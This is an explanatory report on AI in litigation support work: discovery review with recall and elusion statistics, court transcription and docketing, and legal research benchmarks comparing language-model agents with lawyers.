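# AI in paralegal, court reporting and court clerk work: what it does, how reliable it is, and what limits replacement

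## The jobs of paralegals, court reporters and clerks

Paralegals, court reporters and court clerks do much of the work of producing a case file. A paralegal is a trained assistant who does legal work under a lawyer's supervision but may not practise law independently. A court reporter is responsible for the word-for-word record of a proceeding, and a stenographer is a court reporter who uses a shorthand machine. A court clerk receives filings, keeps the case file and issues notices. A law clerk, by contrast, is a lawyer or law graduate who does research and drafting for a judge.

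Artificial intelligence (AI) can now produce much of what paralegals, court reporters and clerks produce, including summaries of evidence, draft motions, rough transcripts and entries on a court's list of filings. It is harder to say whether AI can replace them, because each job combines production tasks, such as typing, sorting and searching, with a responsibility. Whoever supervises the work, keeps custody of the file or certifies that a transcript is accurate answers for the mistakes, even if software does all of the typing.

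### From the first filing to the judgment

Suppose a bakery in Ohio buys an oven from a manufacturer in Indiana, the oven catches fire, and the bakery wants $200,000. According to U.S. Courts' *Civil Cases*, the federal judiciary's guide for the public, a lawsuit begins when the plaintiff (here the bakery) files a complaint saying what the harm was and how the defendant caused it, and asking the court for a remedy. A federal court can hear this case because, according to U.S. Courts, federal courts may hear disputes between residents of different states over more than $75,000. State courts have their own rules, many modelled on the federal ones.

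Before the bakery's law firm files a complaint, a paralegal there collects the invoice, the manual, the fire report and the photographs, phones the employees who saw the fire, looks up the law on defective products and writes a first draft. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Paralegals and Legal Assistants*, the US government's profile of the occupation, lists much the same tasks: gathering facts, legal research, organising files, drafting, obtaining sworn statements, and filing papers with the court. A paralegal may follow a case from beginning to end in a small firm but handle only one phase of it in a large one.

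Somebody must sign this material before it becomes a complaint. At least one lawyer in the case must sign every filing, according to Florida Justice's *Fed. R. Civ. P. 11*, a law firm's summary of the federal rule. By signing, the lawyer certifies that they have made a reasonable inquiry. Under Tennessee's version, Tennessee Courts' *Rule 11.02*, a person makes this certification by signing, filing, submitting or later arguing from a paper, and the rule binds a self-represented litigant (a party without a lawyer) in the same way. The person also certifies that existing law, or a serious argument for changing it, supports the claims.

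In electronic filing, the person responsible for a document need not be the one who prepares or uploads it. The federal rules, in the University of Iowa's *Rules and Laws for Civil Actions* (2025), treat a filing as signed when it is made through a person's account with that person's authorisation and has their name in the signature block. A paralegal or a program could upload the filing, but the signature is still the account holder's. The same rules make the filer responsible for redacting personal details, so that only the last four digits of a social security or bank account number and only a child's initials appear. Software is well suited to the tedious work of finding those numbers in a thousand pages of exhibits, but the filer is still responsible for any that are missed.

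When the complaint reaches the courthouse, the clerk gives the case a number and opens its docket, the chronological list of everything filed, ordered or decided in it. Rule 79, in the University of Iowa's *Title X. District Courts and Clerks*, requires each entry to state briefly what the paper is, or what the judge ordered and when. The clerk also signs and seals the summons, the document that states how long the manufacturer has to respond and that it will lose if it doesn't. The clerk has little discretion in much of this work. If the bakery has completed the summons properly, the clerk must issue it, and the clerk may not refuse a paper solely because its format is wrong.

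Docketing a filing can be as simple as reading a document and typing one line, which invites automation, but the clerk's office also has legal power. When a defendant fails to respond, the clerk may enter a default, and in some cases a default judgment, without a judge. The court can reverse the clerk's action for good cause. Because everyone else relies on the docket, a filing error can have serious effects. If a program logs a defendant's answer as ordinary correspondence, the docket shows no answer, and the defendant may have to argue its way out of a default.

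After the manufacturer answers, the two sides enter discovery, when each must give the other information about the case. This stage usually involves the most documents. The manufacturer might hand over twenty thousand emails, and the bakery's paralegals would sort them, mark the ones that mention overheating and build a timeline. A lawyer would direct their work and has a professional duty to supervise them.

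Discovery also brings in the court reporter, at the deposition, where a witness answers lawyers' questions under oath before any trial. The University of Iowa's *Title V. Disclosures and Discovery (Rules 26-37)* sets out what the presiding officer, typically the court reporter, has to do:

- put the witness under oath and state on the record who is present;
- record the testimony personally, or have someone do so in the officer's presence and under the officer's direction;
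- note every objection, while the questioning continues;
- certify in writing that the witness took the oath and that the record is accurate.

The rule allows shorthand, audio or video recording but restricts who can serve as the officer. By default the officer cannot be a relative or employee of a party or of a party's lawyer, or have a financial interest in the case, although the two sides may agree to hold the deposition before anyone they choose. A witness who asks in time gets 30 days to review the transcript and list changes with reasons, and the officer attaches the list to the certificate. This makes the witness one of the few people outside the profession with a formal chance to catch a transcription error.

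The overwhelming majority of civil cases end before trial, through settlement or a judge's ruling, according to the U.S. Courts. One common route is a motion for summary judgment, a request that the judge decide without a trial because the parties have no real dispute about the facts. A law clerk reads both sides' briefs (their written arguments), looks up the decisions they cite, searches for ones they missed and drafts a memorandum or a proposed order. The judge may accept nearly every word of the draft, but it has no legal force until the judge adopts it, which makes it the judge's decision.

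If the bakery's case does reach trial, two people will keep records of it. The court reporter takes down what everyone says, and a deputy clerk logs each witness and exhibit. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Court Reporters and Simultaneous Captioners* also lists identifying speakers, describing gestures, reading testimony back on request and asking people to clarify what they said among the reporter's duties. If a witness points at a photograph and says "it started about there," those words are useless on an audio recording unless someone notes where the witness pointed. In *Court reporters are fighting back against generative AI*, a mid-2024 article in the American Bar Association's ABA Journal, Kristin Anderson, president of the National Court Reporters Association, said that a reporter who doubts what she heard can have the speaker repeat it. Anderson speaks for a profession with jobs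 at stake, but her point is sound, because a program that processes the recording that evening cannot ask the speaker to repeat or clarify anything.

The U.S. Code's *Title 28—Judiciary and Judicial Procedure* requires federal court reporters to take an oath of office. The reporter, or another person the court designates, certifies the original notes or recording and files them with the clerk, who must keep them for at least ten years. Courts presume a certified transcript is correct until someone shows otherwise, and only a transcript made from certified records counts as official. The statute permits electronic sound recording, so the method can change as long as a designated person still certifies the result. States differ on who that person may be.

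### How the software works

A language model is an AI system trained on text that writes by predicting what comes next. Training adjusts a very large set of internal numbers until the model is good at predicting the next fragment of a word, and developers then train it further to follow instructions. To write, the model assigns a probability to every possible next fragment, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats. It writes case citations the same way, and it cannot look a case up unless someone has connected it to a database.

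Retrieval-augmented generation adds that step by searching a collection, such as a library of court decisions or the manufacturer's emails, for passages that resemble the question. The software then gives those passages to the language model, which uses them to write an answer, usually with links to the sources. The answer can still be wrong if the search returns the wrong passages or the model misstates the right ones.

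An agent is a language model that works through a task in many steps, using tools such as search and file editing. The model writes an instruction ("search for Ohio decisions on defective ovens"), ordinary software carries it out, and the model uses the result to choose the next step. An agent might run thirty searches, open a dozen decisions, draft a brief and save it in the right folder. This is much closer to a paralegal's working day than answering a single question. An early mistake also has more chances to spread, because each step builds on the ones before it.

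Speech recognition converts recorded or live speech into text. The program divides the sound into very short slices, estimates which words could have produced them and picks the most likely sequence. According to the ABA Journal, the software learns both which words a speaker most likely said and which words tend to follow. This helps with mumbling, but it can also replace an unusual word the witness used with a more common one. A separate step, speaker labelling, identifies who said each stretch of speech. Vendors' designs differ. Tony Douglass, chief executive of the court recording company For The Record, told the magazine that its system doesn't use the predictive methods and links the text to the audio and video so that a reader can check one against the other.

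A hallucination usually means AI output that states something false or claims that a source supports something it does not. In law, the most visible kind is the fabricated citation, a reference to a court decision that does not exist. A false description of a real decision is also a hallucination, and it is harder to notice because a quick search will confirm that the case exists.

The table lists the main tasks in the bakery's lawsuit, the software that can do each one, and the person responsible for the result under the federal rules. In the rows on filings, "lawyer" includes self-represented litigants, who are responsible for their own papers.

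| Task | Kind of AI | Who answers for the result |
|---|---|---|
| Sorting and summarising evidence | Language model, often with retrieval | Supervising lawyer |
| Researching the law for a brief | Retrieval-augmented generation, or an agent | Lawyer who signs the brief |
| Drafting a complaint or motion | Language model or agent | Lawyer who signs it |
| Removing personal details from a filing | Language model or simpler pattern-matching software | Whoever makes the filing |
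| Transcribing a deposition | Speech recognition with speaker labelling | Officer who certifies the deposition |
| Transcribing a trial | Speech recognition with speaker labelling | Court reporter or other designated individual who certifies the record |
| Entering filings on the docket | Language model that classifies documents, or an agent | Court clerk |
| Researching and drafting for a judge | Retrieval-augmented generation, or an agent | Judge who issues the order |

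### Why a legal error is hard to undo

Drafting mistakes can have more serious consequences in court work than in many office jobs, partly because judges rely on what the parties submit. Lawyers argue from earlier decisions, and a busy judge cannot read each one. The opposing lawyer and the law clerk are well placed to catch mistakes, but a defendant who never appears has no lawyer to object, and a self-represented opponent may not know how to look up a case. If a false statement of law gets into a court's order, later lawyers can cite the order.

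Deadlines are the second difficulty. The manufacturer generally has 21 days to answer the complaint. Under the federal rules, as the University of Iowa prints them, the day of delivery does not count, weekends and holidays in between do, and a final day that falls on a weekend moves to the next working day. The answer to a summons delivered on Saturday 6 June 2026 is therefore due on Monday 29 June, by midnight in the court's time zone if it is filed electronically. Software can easily calculate the deadline if it has the right delivery date and rule. A party that misses a deadline may ask for more time but must show "excusable neglect", and the court cannot extend the deadline for some steps, such as requesting a new trial.

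Papers filed on time can also do damage. If the manufacturer's answer fails to deny one of the bakery's allegations, other than the amount of damages, the manufacturer has admitted it. So if a drafting program skips paragraph 14 of the complaint, the manufacturer in effect concedes that paragraph, unless the lawyer notices before filing or the court later allows a correction. A clerk's mistake can cause similar harm. The clerk must notify the parties as soon as a judgment goes on the docket, but under Rule 77 a missing notice does not by itself extend the time to appeal, apart from a limited exception in the appellate rules.

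Federal appeals courts review cases on a closed record, according to the law firm Robins Kaplan, and the parties cannot improve their position with new evidence. The Second Circuit's *FRAP 10. The Record On Appeal* reproduces the rule that this record consists of the papers and exhibits filed in the trial court, the transcript if there is one, and a certified copy of the docket entries. Paralegals help prepare the papers, the court reporter makes the transcript, and the clerk keeps the docket, so an uncorrected error in any of the three jobs reaches the appeals court as part of the record. A party who argues that the evidence did not support the verdict must supply a transcript of all the evidence on that point.

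Under the rule, the parties can agree on a correction, or the trial or appeal court can order one, but someone must first spot the error and have something reliable to compare the record with. If there is no transcript, the party who appeals may write a statement from the "best available means", including memory. The other side may object, and the trial court settles the text. These remedies are not always enough. The ABA Journal recounts *Cleveland v. McGervey*, a minor criminal case from 2020 in which the trial court did not switch on its audio system until the prosecution had begun cross-examining. The appeal court could not review the unrecorded part of the trial, so it ordered a new one.

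## Sorting and summarising case documents

Discovery starts with a request, such as the bakery's lawyers asking the oven manufacturer for every document about overheating. The manufacturer must then search its files and hand over the documents that match. Lawyers call these documents "responsive", which roughly means relevant. Under the federal rules, the duty covers material that is relevant, not privileged and proportional to the needs of the case, which means weighing the cost of a search against its likely benefit. As with a complaint, a lawyer must sign the response, this time certifying that it is reasonable for the case.

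Reviewing case documents costs far more than collecting them. A 2012 RAND survey put review at about 73% of the cost of producing electronic documents and collection at 8%, according to Aron Ahmadia and colleagues in the Journal of Technology Law & Policy's *13th Annual UF Law E-Discovery Conference* (2026), an issue on electronic evidence. They also cite a Kansas case in which 322,524 documents cost $791,700 from start to finish, or about $2.45 each. William Hamilton writes in the same issue that dozens of reviewers traditionally sat in warehouse-like rooms, and managers could expect a decision a minute.

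### From collection to production

The manufacturer's lawyers first decide whose files to collect. Software then extracts the text and details such as sender and date. It removes duplicates by computing a short code from each file's contents and keeping one copy wherever the codes match, so an email that went to forty people needs reading only once. Many teams also run keyword searches at this stage and drop every document that contains none of the words. This saves money, but the dropped documents never reach any AI used later. Files without usable text, such as photographs of the burnt oven, need separate handling. When Robert Keeling and colleagues at the law firm Redgrave tested a language model on an old regulatory matter, they had to exclude about 6% of the files because the text was missing, too short or too long.

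In technology-assisted review, software extends human judgments about some documents to the rest. The older kind uses a trained classifier. Lawyers mark a set of documents as relevant or not, and the software learns which language patterns go with each label and predicts labels for the other documents. The lawyers compare those predictions with their own decisions on a separate random set, and add examples until the predictions stop improving. In a variant called continuous learning, the classifier learns from every decision reviewers make during the review, rather than in a separate training stage, and reorders the queue so that the documents most likely to be relevant come up next.

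A language model can grade documents without marked examples. A lawyer writes instructions, much like a manual for human reviewers, that describe the dispute, the people involved and what counts as relevant. The model then grades each document, usually with a short explanation and quotations from the text. Relativity's aiR for Review, the tool in Keeling's test, gives scores from 0 (junk) to 4 (highly relevant). The instructions need testing. Keeling's team tried theirs on batches of fifty documents and revised them twice because the model was treating ordinary industry terms as signs of relevance.

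People then check a random sample, ideally making their own decisions before seeing the software's labels. Someone also has to decide when to stop. With a classifier, the lawyers read down the ranking until relevant documents become rare and leave the rest unread. A language model grades the whole collection, so the lawyers must choose which grades to accept. Ahmadia and colleagues, in the Journal of Technology Law & Policy, argue that the right recall target depends on what is at stake, and reject the common belief that a review is complete at 75% or 80%. Three of the five authors work for Relativity, which has an interest in how courts judge its product, but their advice matches the proportionality rule.

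The last step before production is the check for privileged documents, chiefly confidential communications in which a client seeks or receives legal advice. A model can flag documents likely to be privileged by looking for lawyers' names and requests for advice. Acceptable average accuracy is not enough at this step, because disclosing a single email that sets out the manufacturer's legal strategy can do more harm than disclosing a thousand irrelevant ones. The law firm Arnold & Porter (2026) advises that a person should still review the results, since the supervising lawyer is responsible for the classifications. It also advises that lawyers should first check how the vendor handles confidential data.

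### Estimating what the software missed

Recall is the share of the relevant documents that the review found, and precision is the share of the selected documents that were relevant. Precision is easy to measure because people can read what the software selected. Recall depends on how many relevant documents are among the unread ones, which lawyers estimate from a sample.

Suppose the software selects 20,000 documents from a collection of 100,000, and reviewers find that 8,000 of them are relevant. The reviewers then read a random sample of 1,500 from the 80,000 discarded documents and find 15 relevant ones, which is 1%. Lawyers call this percentage the elusion rate. One per cent of 80,000 is 800, which gives the following estimates:

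| | Relevant | Not relevant | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selected | 8,000 | 12,000 | 20,000 |
| Discarded (estimated) | 800 | 79,200 | 80,000 |

Precision = 8,000 ÷ 20,000 = 40%

Recall = 8,000 ÷ (8,000 + 800) = about 91%

Another random sample might have contained 10 or 22 relevant documents. The usual way to express this uncertainty is a 95% confidence interval, a range calculated by a method that captures the true figure in about 95 of 100 repeated samples. For 15 documents in 1,500, the range is roughly 0.56% to 1.64%. That means the software missed between about 450 and 1,300 documents, and recall is between about 86% and 95%. If the sample had contained no relevant documents, a shortcut called the rule of three would put the upper limit at 3 ÷ 1,500, or 0.2%, which is still up to 160 missed documents.

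A low elusion rate does not guarantee high recall. Ahmadia and colleagues give the example of 500,000 documents, of which about 10,000 are relevant. A sample of 1,500 from the discarded pile contains 10 relevant documents, an elusion rate of 0.67%, which looks better than the 1% above. But the discarded pile is so large that this rate implies about 3,290 missed relevant documents. Estimated recall is 67%, with a confidence interval of 41% to 83%.

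Sampling only the discarded pile also misses reviewers' mistakes. In the first example, reviewers rejected 12,000 of the documents that the software had selected. If they were wrong about 1,000 of those, true recall would be about 82%, but the sample from the other 80,000 would not show those errors. A random sample from the whole collection, checked by someone who took no part in the review, would catch both kinds of mistake.

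### Language models, classifiers and contract lawyers

This problem appeared in a test that Redgrave published in June 2026. Keeling and colleagues reviewed 45,004 documents from a public archive on the opioid industry twice, once with aiR and once with a Relativity classifier and a 24-person team. Keeling describes the collection as deliberately difficult in *Results Are In*, an article on Relativity's website. An expert independently labelled a random sample of 1,000 documents and found 73 relevant ones. Measured against those labels, aiR had higher recall than the team (88% against 64%) but lower precision (29% against 39%).

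*Gen AI TAR*, Cameron's critical reading of the study for the trade publication Legal IT Insider, reports that a quality check by the team itself had put the team's recall at 100%. The check sampled documents that the process had set aside, but it could not detect relevant documents that reviewers had read and wrongly rejected. The classifier had also been trained on those wrong decisions. Cameron blames the narrow check more than the classifier, and the figures support him.

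Cormack and Grossman (2026), in *Comparing GenAI to Machine Learning and Manual Review for eDiscovery*, reanalysed the data in October and concluded that the headline comparison was unfair. In the classifier review, a document counted as found only if a junior contract lawyer also marked it relevant. In the aiR review, the model's label was final. Cormack and Grossman compared the two tools under the same rule:

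| Who made the final decision | Classifier's recall | Language model's recall |
|---|---|---|
| As first published: lawyers for the classifier, software for the language model | 64% | 88% |
| Contract lawyers for both | 64% | 60% |
| Software for both | 97% | 88% |

The 97% figure makes the classifier look better than it was, because reaching it required a queue of 34,409 of the 45,004 documents, and few companies would hand over three-quarters of a collection. Still, the reanalysis removes most of the language model's apparent advantage. The contract lawyers had rejected 34% of the documents that the expert considered relevant, which limited the recall of any process that gave them the final say.

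The expert's labels were also an imperfect standard. Keeling's team showed him the model's reasoning on documents he had marked as not relevant. Out of 151 close calls, he changed his mind about ten and moved six more to borderline, according to Cameron. He may have been correcting real mistakes, or he may have been persuaded by a fluent explanation. Nobody tested whether similar explanations would also have changed his mind about documents he had marked relevant, and no second expert judged the changes.

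The saving in labour is much clearer than any difference in accuracy. Cameron reports that the aiR review took 18 hours of one lawyer's time, while the team took 1,123 hours. An older kind of classifier can bring a similar saving, so the threat to jobs in first-pass review predates language models. Cormack and Grossman matched aiR's results with a classifier of this kind that needed 2,000 human decisions, or about 33 hours at a document a minute. They developed that method themselves, and the comparison covers only one heavily publicised body of litigation, so other collections may give different results.

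### Why courts accept measured error

Judges accepted machine review partly because older methods had done badly whenever researchers measured them. Ahmadia and colleagues recount the best-known example, a 1985 experiment by David Blair and M. E. Maron. Experienced legal staff believed their keyword searches had found at least 75% of the relevant documents, but the true figure was about 20%. In 2011 Grossman and Cormack reported that human reviewers had missed between 20% and 75% of relevant documents. Software that misses 10% looks acceptable beside those figures, and lawyers can estimate how many it misses before handing documents to the other side, which they have rarely done for human review.

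In *Da Silva Moore v. Publicis Groupe* (2012), Andrew Peck was the first judge to approve computer-assisted review. He cited studies of its accuracy and required an appropriate process with quality control. In 2015, the court in *Rio Tinto v. Vale* called it "black letter law", meaning settled law, that courts will let a party use such software on its own documents. The law requires a reasonable, good-faith search but allows for error. A New York federal court wrote in 2014 that nobody "could or should expect perfection" from document production. Validation figures can also count against a party, as in a 2018 antitrust case against airlines, where they showed serious deficiencies in one side's production.

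*Schulte v. LinkedIn*, filed on 1 July 2026, was the first federal ruling to accept a language model's final decisions on relevance. LinkedIn narrowed its files with 25 search strings and used aiR to decide which of the remaining documents to hand over, while people checked samples from each category. *Court greenlights generative AI for document review* (Peck, 2026) presents the ruling as an extension of *Da Silva Moore*. Peck, who wrote it after leaving the bench for the law firm DLA Piper, has an obvious attachment to that line of cases, but the court did treat aiR as one more form of technology-assisted review.

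*Schulte* is weaker support for measured error than it appears, because the plaintiffs never challenged the use of aiR. They asked the judge to make LinkedIn run it on every file and disclose its elusion estimates and error rate. The judge refused because they had not shown a specific defect in the search strings or the production. According to ACEDS's *You Can’t Compel What You Didn’t Negotiate* (2026), a case commentary for discovery specialists, the parties' agreement required only notice that such software was in use. The plaintiffs therefore received documents that a model had chosen but did not learn how many it had missed. The order is also nonprecedential, as ComplexDiscovery notes, so other judges need not follow it.

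Parties can get more by agreement. Six days after *Schulte*, another judge in the same federal district signed an agreed order in *James v. Cerebras*. eDiscovery Today's *Comprehensive ESI Protocol Includes Hyperlinked Files, Generative AI and More* (2026) reports that the order requires logs of changes to the model's instructions, sampling of the discarded documents at 95% confidence, and an elusion rate of no more than 3%. In the example of 100,000 documents, 3% elusion would still mean 2,400 missed documents and a recall of only 77%. Parties can also disagree about which measure to use. The law firm Sidley describes a 2024 case against OpenAI in which the two sides argued over whether to use recall or elusion.

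Australian lawyers have been more cautious about language models. In *AI and the evolution of document review and production*, McQuillen and McCann (2026) recommend continuous learning where a court or regulator must approve the method, because Australian courts have not yet developed standards for judging generative AI.

### Summaries, chronologies and deposition digests

Relevance is a yes-or-no question, so a second reader can check the answer. Paralegals also condense documents into new ones, which are much harder to check. Data extraction puts the same details from many documents into a table, such as the date, model number and fault in each of 600 repair reports. A chronology lists events by date and gives a source for each. A deposition digest reduces several hundred pages of testimony to a few, with page and line numbers so a lawyer can find the original words.

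If the material is too long for a language model to process at once, the software may split it into sections, summarise each one and combine the results, or it may use retrieval-augmented generation, which searches for relevant passages and summarises only those. A fact can be lost if the search misses it or if the model leaves it out when condensing the text. Extraction is the easiest of these jobs to check because an empty cell in a table is visible. In chronologies, a model may confuse the date of a document with the date of an event it mentions. If an email from 9 March mentions a failure "last Tuesday", the entry belongs under that Tuesday, but the model may put it under 9 March.

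The best-known comparison of legal tools with lawyers on such tasks is now mainly of historical interest. In February 2025 the testing company Vals AI published results for seven tasks and products from four vendors: Harvey, Thomson Reuters (CoCounsel), vLex (Vincent AI) and Vecflow (Oliver). Vendors chose which tasks to enter. Law firms supplied the questions and documents, lawyers from an outside provider did the same work, and automated software scored every response against model answers. Artificial Lawyer's *Vals Publishes Results of First Legal AI Benchmark Study* gives these results:

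| Task | Result |
|---|---|
| Extracting data | At least one tool beat the lawyers' 71.1% |
| Answering questions about documents | Harvey 94.8%, CoCounsel 89.6%, lawyers 70.1% |
| Summarising documents | CoCounsel led with 77.2%, and every tool entered beat the lawyers |
| Analysing transcripts | Every tool entered beat the lawyers |
| Building a chronology | Harvey and the lawyers tied at 80.2% |
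| Redlining (marking changes to a contract) | Lawyers 79.7%, ahead of every tool |
| Research in EDGAR, the US database of company filings | Lawyers 70.1%, Oliver 55.2% |

The lawyers outperformed the AI tools on the two tasks that went furthest beyond finding and condensing text. Law360's *Harvey Leads In Benchmarking Study Against Human Lawyers* reports that the tools did better on easy cases and fell short on complex ones. Law360 belongs to LexisNexis, which withdrew its product from all the tasks in the benchmarking report.

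The newer tests provide little evidence about summaries. The follow-up in Vals AI's *VLAIR* turned to legal research, and Redgrave's opioid study measured only relevance. In their earlier test, on 1,600 documents, Keeling and colleagues also had the model sort documents by legal issue. Recall was 83.9% for simple relevance, but results on issues were mixed and depended on how subtle the issue was. That test used a May 2024 version of GPT-4o, several generations behind current models, so it probably understates the performance of tools a firm can buy today. Cameron's objection applies to any model. He knows of no study that validates summaries or chronologies the way samples validate sorting, because nobody has an answer key for them.

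Omissions from a digest of testimony are very hard to find because they leave the lawyer no page to look up. Suppose an oven manufacturer's engineer testifies on page 212 of a transcript that the thermostat failed in two earlier tests. If the digest says five tests and cites page 212, a lawyer who looks up the page will see the mistake. If the digest leaves the answer out, the lawyer can discover the gap only by reading the transcript, which is the work the digest was meant to save. A missing qualification is almost as hard to spot. "The thermostat failed in two tests" is accurate but misleading if the engineer added that both tests used a discarded prototype.

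A lawyer can therefore use links to sources to check whether the documents support what a summary says (its precision), but not whether the summary left anything out (its recall). Cameron cites Grossman's point that a citation shows the software used the right document, not that it interpreted the document correctly. Hamilton writes in the Journal of Technology Law & Policy that fluent summaries encourage readers to accept them uncritically.

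Vals AI could mark omissions because it had model answers setting out what a good response should contain. A law firm can do this on a small scale by having a paralegal digest thirty randomly chosen pages of a transcript without seeing the software's version, and comparing the two. This gives a rough rate of omissions, but the rate matters less than in document review. Most of the 800 missed emails in the earlier example probably repeat information in other emails, while the engineer's answer on page 212 may be the only evidence that the manufacturer knew about the fault.

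## Legal research and drafting by AI agents

Readers of legal research, like readers of a deposition digest, cannot see what the author left out. A brief can describe five real decisions correctly and omit a sixth that overruled them. Researchers can test for such omissions if lawyers write the questions and list in advance everything a correct answer must contain. Several groups ran such tests in 2025 and 2026. GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, completed 73% of the tasks in one test and 7% in another, and much of that gap probably comes from differences in checklist length.

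### One research request, step by step

*Legal Research Bench* (Drozdov, Chen and colleagues, 2026) includes a published test question that resembles the bakery's dispute. A Virginia haulage company chose two refrigerated trailers from a manufacturer. A finance company bought them for $85,000 each and leased them to the haulier for five years. Both compressors failed four months after delivery, and the manufacturer went bankrupt without honouring its warranty. The lease makes the payments "absolute and unconditional". The haulier has stopped paying and wants to know whether it can do that, and whether the finance company is responsible for the defective trailers.

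An agent has to split this into smaller questions. Is the contract a "finance lease", which Virginia law treats differently from an ordinary rental? Has the haulier legally accepted the trailers? Did the finance company give any warranty of its own? If the agent overlooks one of these, its answer will be incomplete even if every later step goes well.

The agent then searches. Drozdov and colleagues gave each model five tools: a web search, a search of the court-decision database CourtListener, a page reader, a tool for querying documents the agent had already saved, and one for submitting the answer. Poor searching limits the rest of the agent's work. On the trailer question, the model Grok 4.3 relied on web search alone, without using CourtListener. It cited three authorities and earned 76% of the marks.

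The agent saves the full text of each decision and retrieves the passages it needs. A passage read alone can mislead, because it may summarize the losing side's argument or state a rule that has an exception two pages later. In the trailer case, the Virginia statute makes a lessee's promise to pay irrevocable once the lessee accepts the goods, but only in a finance lease that is not a consumer lease. To show that the rule applies, the agent must also retrieve the definitions of those terms.

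The next step is to check that each authority is still good law, meaning that no legislature has repealed it and no higher court has overruled it. Lawyers normally use a citator, a database that lists how later decisions have treated a case. None of the five tools is a citator, so the agents had to look for later decisions themselves. The thirteen models still gave complete answers to 28.7% of the questions that depended on whether a rule was still valid, slightly more than the 27.2% for all questions.

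An authority can also be valid but come from the wrong jurisdiction. Vals AI's *Legal Research Bench* (2026), the results page for the same test, includes a sample answer that concludes from the Virginia statute that the haulier must keep paying, but also relies on a 2011 Iowa decision. That decision supports the point but does not bind a Virginia court, and a careful paralegal would look for a Virginia decision first.

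Finally, the agent drafts the answer and cites its sources. The lawyers' model answers averaged 536 words, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote about 2,320. In the sample answers that Drozdov and colleagues read, most of the extra length was headings, background and explanations of undisputed points, which somebody still has to check.

Citations can fail even when the content is right. Kimi K2.6 made 174 tool calls on the trailer question and covered every point on the checklist, but it cited no authority. Claude Opus 4.8 cited eight valid authorities but missed one point. Across the whole test, 4.3% of answers had complete content but failed because a link was invalid or did not lead to the authority the agent named. Hallucinations are a separate danger. Drozdov and colleagues cite earlier research that found them in 17% to 33% of queries to commercial legal tools.

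The agents' advantage comes mostly from searching and reading. When Drozdov and colleagues removed the tools and allowed one attempt from memory, Claude Opus 4.8's share of complete answers fell from 42.9% to 8.7%. But more searching did not reliably help, as Opus scored highest of the thirteen models while taking the fewest steps.

### How often the research is complete

Legal Research Bench, a test run by Vals AI, has 413 questions in eight areas of US law. Vals AI describes them as the kind of research that junior associates and paralegals routinely do. Fifteen practising attorneys wrote and reviewed the questions, spending about four hours on each. Each question has a checklist of 1 to 31 items that a correct answer must contain, with an average of 9.35. The main result is the all-pass score, the share of questions on which every required item was right.

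The best all-pass score in August 2026 was 55.3%, compared with 90.6% when partial credit was given. By 5 November, the best all-pass score was 55.77%, from Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, which completed 116 of the leaderboard's 208 private questions. That is one more question than the August record, although the November list does not include GPT-6.2 Astra or Claude Fable 5.2. Prices vary much more than scores among the top models. Of the three models that completed 115 questions, Muse Spark 1.3 Max took about five minutes and cost $0.59 per question, while Claude Fable 5.1 took 57 minutes and cost $23.06.

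The area of law makes a large difference:

| Area of law | Questions | Average all-pass, 91 models | Best model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health | 30 | 48.8% | 80.0% |
| Administrative and regulatory | 66 | 39.9% | 69.7% |
| Civil litigation | 27 | 31.1% | 63.0% |
| Business and commercial | 43 | 30.7% | 62.8% |
| Constitutional and civil rights | 38 | 29.0% | 55.3% |
| Criminal | 57 | 27.8% | 59.6% |
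| Immigration | 11 | 26.3% | 54.5% |
| Family | 22 | 15.9% | 45.5% |

Some of these groups are small. The best result in family law is ten correct answers out of 22, so two more would raise it by nine percentage points. Still, family law also came last in the earlier run on all 413 questions. One likely reason is that models did best on questions about regulations, which health and administrative questions often involve. Family law depends more on state statutes and on how courts have applied them.

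Questions that require the agent to reconcile several authorities, such as conflicting decisions or the laws of two states, were the hardest type. The average all-pass score on them was 20.7%, compared with 28.4% overall, and every model did worse on them than on the rest. Drozdov and colleagues found that longer rubrics did not explain the gap. These questions had slightly shorter rubrics, and the gap remained after a statistical adjustment for rubric length and number of sources. This matters for litigation because opposing briefs usually concentrate on the points where the authorities conflict.

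Most incomplete answers were right on the main point. Each rubric gives the most weight to the central legal conclusions, and the thirteen models in the paper missed at least one of those on 29.5% of questions. These misses account for about 41% of the failures. Most of the other failed answers lacked something less central, such as a particular statute or a controlling decision. A supervising lawyer who noticed these gaps could fix many of them quickly.

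### Drafting from a client's files

*Open-Sourcing Harvey's Long Horizon Legal Agent Benchmark* (Grupen, Pereyra and Pereyra, 2026) describes a test built by the vendor Harvey, with tasks modelled on a partner's request to an associate. The agent receives an instruction of about fifty words and a folder of relevant and irrelevant documents, and must produce a finished piece of work. In one example, a company is buying a software firm for $458 million. The agent must find the contracts that a change of owner would affect, rate the risks and write a memo for the board. The rubric for that memo has 57 criteria covering nine legal issues.

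Agents tend to read the files, run some analysis and write a draft, but only some then check it. In *Initial Results on Legal Agent Benchmark* (2026), Grupen, Pereyra and Pereyra report that agents that checked and revised their draft scored 1.5 points higher on average, while those that never went back to it scored 1.2 points lower. These differences are large on a test where the best model at the time scored 7.1%. But they are correlations, and better models may simply check their work more often.

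The latest results, in Vals AI's *HLAB-Vals-1.1* (2026, updated 19 November), put Google's Gemini 4 Argon first. It completed 27.1% of 120 private tasks and met 96.3% of the criteria. GPT 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 both marked every criterion, and the published score is the average of their results. A model's general ability is a poor guide to its rank. Claude Fable 5.2, one of the strongest general models, completed 5% of the tasks, while Muse Ember completed 25% at $0.12 per task.

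The rise from 7.1% in May to 27.1% in November does not measure progress, because the test changed too. Harvey has since removed 17 criteria that no answer could satisfy and replaced a source document that did not match its task. Vals AI also changed the software around the models so that, for example, a run no longer fails when it exceeds the amount of text a model can handle. A third version, in Artificial Analysis' *Announcing Harvey LAB-AA* (2026), had a best score of 14.2% in July, but it used different tools and a single AI judge, and required exact file names. Newer models have probably improved, but these figures cannot show by how much.

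### Why 96% of the criteria means 27% of the tasks

Harvey's public set has 1,250 tasks and just over 75,000 criteria, or about 60 per task. If a model had a 96.3% chance of satisfying each criterion, and each error were independent of the others, its chance of completing a 60-criterion task would be:

0.963^60 ≈ 0.10, or 10%

Gemini 4 Argon completed 27%. Part of the difference could come from rubrics of different lengths, because short ones are much easier to pass. *RRSI* (2026), a study of agent software that used 160 of Harvey's tasks, gives a range of 20 to 100 criteria per task. The table keeps the average at 60 and the errors independent, and changes only the lengths:

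| Length of the rubrics | Expected all-pass score |
|---|---|
| 60 criteria in every task | 10% |
| Evenly spread from 20 to 100 | 15% |
| Half with 20, half with 100 | 25% |
| Observed on the private tasks | 27% |

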